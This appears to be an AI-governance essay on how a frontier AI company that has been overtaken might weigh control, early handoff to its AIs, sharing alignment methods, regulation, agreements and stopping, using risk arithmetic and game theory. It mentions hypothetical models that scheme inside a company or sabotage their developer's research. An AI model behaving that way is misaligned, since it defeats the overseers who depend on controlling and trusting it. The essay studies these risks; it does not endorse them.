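Suppose, for illustration, that p_own is 20 percent and p_out is 30 percent. The total risk is then 44 percent. If better control cuts p_own to 5 percent, the total falls to 33.5 percent. The company has removed three-quarters of the risk from its own models but less than a quarter of the total, and even perfect control would leave 30 percent. A company that left p_own at 20 percent but somehow cut p_out to 10 percent would do better, with a total of 28 percent.

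The risks are probably not independent. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so a flaw in one company's method may be present in another's. If the failures overlapped completely, so that the company's models caused a catastrophe only where an outside system would cause one anyway, the total risk would be 30 percent both before and after the improvement.

The company's caution may also raise p_out if slowing down to improve control lets a careless rival take the lead. In the example, a rise from 30 to 41 percent would cancel the whole benefit of cutting p_own to 5 percent. But the company can also lower p_out if its controlled models repair software or improve other defences that protect people from outside systems.

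The formula assumes that any developer's system could cause the catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model of an AI race, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor chooses how safe to be and only the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. In that model, the company's own safety reduces the total risk only in proportion to its chance of winning. If the rival's risk is 30 percent and the company has an even chance of winning, cutting the company's risk from 20 to 5 percent lowers the total from 25 to 17.5 percent. If the rival has overtaken it and its chance of winning has dropped to one in ten, the same improvement lowers the total only from 29 to 27.5 percent.

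On either view, the strategy also has to lower p_out, and this becomes more important as the lead runs out.

### Four kinds of arrival

In the mildest case, the rival restricts and monitors its models as well as the leader does. If each company's models carry an independent 5 percent risk, the total is just under 10 percent. Nearly all the unfinished safety work keeps its value, because the rival can use it and test it on models that the leader didn't train. The leader can also influence this rival, and the two can compare test results and warn each other about near misses. But the rival may become less careful when a third company catches up with both.

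If a careless rival catches up, the leader's half-finished restrictions will help little, since they were designed for the leader's own servers and staff. A half-finished alignment method is more useful if the rival wants it. The leader's most valuable product may be evidence, because a well-documented case of a model sabotaging its developer's research could alarm the rival's engineers, investors or regulators even if nobody yet knows how to fix the problem. The leader has some influence because the rival is an organisation with managers it can talk to and a government that can regulate it. The leader has much less influence if that government is hostile or doesn't believe in the danger.

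After an open-weight release, nobody has that kind of authority over all the copies. An alignment method may make the published model safer by default, but users can undo this by retraining the model. Defensive work still keeps most of its value. The leader can best influence the outcome before publication, by offering the developer its test results or asking it to wait. After publication, the leader's main option is to help defenders prepare.

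A stolen copy differs from other outside systems because it is the leader's own model. Any alignment training already in the weights goes with it, at least until the thief retrains it, but the monitoring and restrictions stay behind. A company that relied entirely on control would therefore have protected nobody from the copy. If the model is scheming inside the company, the stolen copy is scheming too. The leader can do most about this risk before a theft, through security. After a theft, it still knows the model well, so it can tell defenders what the model is good at and use its own copy to look for the flaws that the stolen one would find.

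### Catching up, handing over or obstructing

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap describes four end states that prevent misaligned superintelligence:

- The leading project solves alignment in a way that scales to much stronger models, and spreads the solution to its competitors.
- It outraces all of them.
- Regulation stops the competitors, either by barring them from building such systems or by making everyone use the alignment solution.
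- It stops them by sabotage.

The roadmap lists options for the period after a handoff, when AIs manage the leading project. A company that loses its lead before then has similar choices, but it starts from behind. It can resume scaling, hand off early, stop and give away its safety results, seek regulation or an agreement, or obstruct its rivals.

Resuming scaling makes sense if the company can still control the stronger models it would build, and if getting back to the front would let it reduce the outside risk. Redwood Research allows that a developer may sometimes lower overall risk by going past the point where it can be confident its AIs are aligned, for example because it urgently needs capabilities that would let it slow others down. The danger is that the company becomes a second reckless developer and the first one doesn't slow down.

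People who are behind seem to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race game. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about how an AI company's board would behave, but it supports the worry that a company will find its own safety standards less convincing once it has lost the lead. The company could guard against this by deciding, while it is still ahead, what evidence it would need before scaling again.

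There is also an argument that falling behind makes caution pointless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if ruin is equally likely whoever builds the system first, delay has no value as a hedge. A rational developer then goes first, because it prefers some chance of controlling the outcome to certain helplessness. This follows if the premise is true, but a company that paused to make its models safer did so because it thought that care changes the odds. If it was right, the odds depend on who builds the system and how, and rushing back into the race gives up some of the safety that was its reason for wanting to be first.

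The company could instead hand off to its AIs early, before it has finished checking them. This is the best choice only if the models are capable enough for the job and the danger from outside is growing faster than further testing can reduce the danger from its own models. If another month of testing would lower the chance of handing off to scheming models by three percentage points, but the delay would add five points to the outside risk, waiting would make things worse. Nobody is likely to know either number well, and Redwood expects developers will have to guess.

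Redwood guesses that AIs that start out in good shape would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. An overtaken company no longer has that lead. Redwood mentions two things that might make up for losing it. A long time may pass between the handoff and the first outside threat large enough to be catastrophic, and the AIs may be able to gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or spreading better safety methods. Both depend on the AIs being trustworthy, and the company had no time to establish that. If the AIs are schemers, a later rescue, such as a change of government policy, would come too late.

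Putting off the decision can also lead to further delay. A company's current models might have been able to deal with the rival in March, but by June they are too weak. The company then trains stronger ones, which takes more time and produces models that need more checking.

Obstructing rivals is the most dangerous of these options. The roadmap includes sabotage among its end states, and Carlsmith reports that Hendrycks and colleagues have some hope that countries will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. Carlsmith sees an advantage in that such threats could emerge from existing rivalries without anyone designing a treaty. But he thinks the arrangement would be dangerously unstable, because it would fail if countries learned to defend their projects, and direct attacks could start a war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues warn that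 even the contest for superintelligence could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear.

These proposals mainly concern states. A private company that attacked a competitor would break the law, and it would be least able to win the resulting fight just after falling behind. It would also be using untrusted models for the kind of work its restrictions are meant to prevent.

### When rivals would use a shared method

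If the company can't stop its rivals from building dangerous systems, it can try to make those systems safer. Publishing an alignment method is easy, but the method only helps if rivals adopt it. Whether a rival does depends on how much the method costs to use, how well it works on the rival's models, how seriously the rival takes the risk, and whether the law requires it.

As a rough example, suppose a safety method would delay a rival's next model enough for the rival to lose 5 percent of what it expects to gain from success. If the rival puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and the method would halve it, adopting the method is in its interest, because it would gain about 10 percentage points of safety while giving up 5 percent of its expected gain. A rival that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent would gain only half a point, so it would refuse. The first rival would also refuse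 if the method transferred badly to its models and removed only a tenth of the risk, because it would then gain just two points.

According to the roadmap, the outcome depends on the alignment tax, meaning the extra resources or lost performance that alignment requires. If the tax is low enough, competitors will use the leader's solution, and the result could be a world with many aligned AIs under different developers. If it stays high, competitors who are racing hard won't accept it, and their systems will probably go rogue. An overtaken leader should therefore often choose to reduce a method's alignment tax rather than perfect the method.

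A method might work poorly for a rival because it relies on the leader's own training data, tools or way of building models. The best methods in Chen's experiments also worked on larger models than the one the agents had trained, but a rival's newest model may differ in more than size. The leader can improve the odds by testing its methods on several open-weight models before publishing them, and by releasing the code and failed attempts along with a description. The rival also needs people who can make the method work, and it may not have hired them if it has neglected safety.

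Making safety work more productive can also encourage developers to move faster. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models developers that compete for a prize while each has an independent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. When safety work becomes more productive, they become safer, but they also shift some of the effort they save to performance. In a version where safety gets harder to achieve as performance rises, some of the safety benefit could disappear. Persuasion alone may also fail in this model, because every developer benefits equally from one developer's safety work. Each would therefore prefer that the others do it, and a developer that does it becomes easier to beat.

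*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the one that worries less, because the more worried one won't compromise as much on safety to stay competitive. The result concerns cheaper inputs for AI development, and I wouldn't take it as a reason to give a reckless company more chips. But it suggests that a leader should put effort into helping the rivals least likely to ask for its safety methods, since more careful rivals may need the help less.

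A legal duty can work even on companies that don't believe in the risk. Carlsmith favours a domestic system in which every company must submit a safety case to a neutral body before taking a potentially dangerous step, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft they don't build. Companies could keep their trade secrets and go on competing, and none would fall behind because of the alignment tax, since all would bear it. The leader's unfinished safety work could help set the standard, for example by showing which tests miss a scheming model. However, officials may suspect that a company that has just lost its lead wants rules mainly to slow down the new front-runner. Its proposals will be more believable if it made them while it was ahead.

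Whether a rival adopts a shared method could matter as much as how well the company controls its own models. In the combined-risk example, suppose the company has already cut its own risk to 5 percent, and adopting the method would halve the rival's 30 percent risk. With a 60 percent chance of adoption, the average risk from the rival falls to 21 percent, and the total risk falls from 33.5 to about 25 percent. This reduction is more than half as large as the one the company achieved by improving control of its own models, but the rival may never use the method.

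### What an agreement would have to survive

Domestic law doesn't bind a foreign rival, so an overtaken leader may also ask its government to seek an international agreement. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*'s Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives its four principles. The deal would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated research, make the work of frontier training centres public, let companies in several countries reach similar capability, and keep progress reversible by having the parties destroy computers built under the deal if the agreement broke down.

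Being overtaken would matter much less under such a deal, because no company would be allowed to race far ahead and everyone could read the others' alignment methods. But the deal would be hard to reach. Carlsmith points out that sharing that much information would mean the leading country giving up its advantage in algorithms, which its security services would find very hard to accept. A company that has fallen behind also has less to offer the front-runner in exchange for slowing down.

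An agreement might also fail because reaching a given level of AI performance takes less and less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up a little more than two years into a pause. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. Efficiency might improve more slowly if the pause also slowed research, or faster if the rogue project had AIs to do its research.

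After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, one critic argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on publishing such ideas. Someone else asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. A defender replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building world-ending AI, but he is much less hopeful about decades. A few years would still be several times longer than the leads companies have had in 2026.

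### Two stable outcomes

Carlsmith's example of two countries suggests that AI development isn't necessarily the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is, so an agreement could hold. In the example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

What a country should do also depends on how much it values the futures in which people survive. Carlsmith gives no figures, so suppose a country values a world order that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at zero. If only the country rushes, its expected value is half of 100, or 50. If only the rival rushes, it is 40 percent of 40, or 16. If neither does, it is 90 percent of 70, or 63. If both rush and each is equally likely to arrive first, it is the average of 50 and 16, or 33.

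| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 63 | 16 |
| Rush | 50 | 33 |

The country does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by rushing if its rival rushes. If the rival sees the game the same way, both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes, because neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or sometimes a trust dilemma. The game is still dangerous, but a country doesn't need to be altruistic to keep its promise if it expects the other to do the same.

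With these values, the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 57 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the same problem, concludes that cooperation can be the sound strategy as well as the nicer one. In one of its examples, the United States thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. That leaves an 80 percent chance that China holds back, which would also be enough with the values in the table.

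Companies may find it harder, because there are more of them. Even if each of five rivals had a 90 percent chance of holding back and they decided independently, the chance that all five did so would be only 59 percent, just above the threshold.

The result also depends on how much the players want to win. If the country valued a shared world order at 50 instead of 70, mutual restraint would be worth 45, less than the 50 it could get by rushing alone. Rushing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives another example. Two companies can each take a risk that triples their payoff but has an independent one-in-two chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. A company that takes the risk alone can expect 1.5, so both take it and each can expect only 0.75.

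Whether the two systems' failures are independent matters here, as it did in the combined-risk formula. The table assumes that only the system that arrives first creates risk. If both countries' systems could cause extinction and their failures were independent, the risk after a race would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 percent. Racing against a rival that rushes would then be worth only 14, less than the 16 the country gets by staying out, and mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds the same pattern in its own game about self-improving AI. In that game, neither side wants to start when the danger is high and the two sides' risks add up. If the risks add up but the danger is moderate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risks don't add up at all, it is a stag hunt. The paper suggests that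 reality is probably somewhere between the extremes.

This assumes that the countries have roughly correct beliefs about the danger. Suppose one mistakenly puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent whatever either country does. With the same values as before, it expects 95 from rushing alone and 66.5 from mutual restraint, and it would rush whether or not its rival did. It also expects 66.5 if both rush, so it sees nothing to gain from a deal in which both slow down. The other country may understand the danger and still do best by rushing in response. Because one side's mistake is enough to prevent mutual restraint, persuasive evidence about misaligned AI is one of the more useful things a leader can produce before it loses its lead.

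A mistaken belief about the rival can do the same damage. If each country is sure the other is racing, both will race and so confirm each other's suspicion. Rendall and colleagues write that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials could create the race they believe they are responding to. Secrecy makes such a race more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, high risk can rule out a perpetual race between two firms, but pacing is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities.

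### Dropping out of the race

If the company has neither an agreement nor a safe way to catch up, it can stop developing stronger models. Carlsmith distinguishes this from using up a lead, because the company accepts that it will fall behind. It might do so because the risk of continuing is too high, because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. It can still do safety research for others to use.

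A company could stop scaling, put all its resources into safety and preparing a handoff, and give the results to whoever carries one out. Greenblatt and Larsen call this option "self immolation" and take it seriously. If the company had been using 6 percent of its research computing for safety, as Anthropic did in a sample week, it could increase that amount roughly sixteenfold for as long as it could pay for the computers. But customers may leave as its models fall behind, and some of its researchers may prefer to work on frontier models.

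Stopping also makes a company's warnings more credible. Officials have heard many warnings from companies that then released a stronger model, and they would find it harder to dismiss one from a company that had given up its competitive position. Stopping might persuade a government to regulate or a rival to believe that restraint is possible. It would be less persuasive if the company had already fallen far behind, because people might reasonably conclude that it stopped only because it was losing.

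The usual objection to stopping is that it leaves the future to those who continue. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that the AI safety community's efforts would mostly slow progress in the United States and let people elsewhere go fast. Time published the same worry about companies, that if a safer one pauses, a more reckless one may decide what happens. The safer company's safety results would then help only if the reckless one used them. Greenblatt and Larsen think rivals may well fail to implement methods shared with them, but they warn that this belief is convenient for a company that wants to keep going.

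Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the assumption that winning the race benefits the winner. She argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. A company that has no way to control what it would build gains nothing by building it first, so it would give up only an imagined advantage by letting rivals take the lead.

The combined-risk example allows a rough comparison between stopping and staying in the race. If the company stops, its own risk falls from 5 percent to about zero, which by itself lowers the total only from 33.5 to 30 percent. If its free safety methods then bring the rival's average risk down to 21 percent, the total is 21 percent. If the company stayed in the race with a 5 percent risk of its own, it would have to bring the rival's risk below about 17 percent to do better. It might manage this if being at the front gave it more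 influence over rivals and governments, or better models for defensive work. If its presence mainly made the rival hurry, stopping would be safer.

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any company will stop, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. They also find it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously moral choice, even if a less scrupulous company took its place. The decision may be easier for a company that has already paused and been overtaken than for one still in front, because it has no lead left to give up and only has to stay paused.
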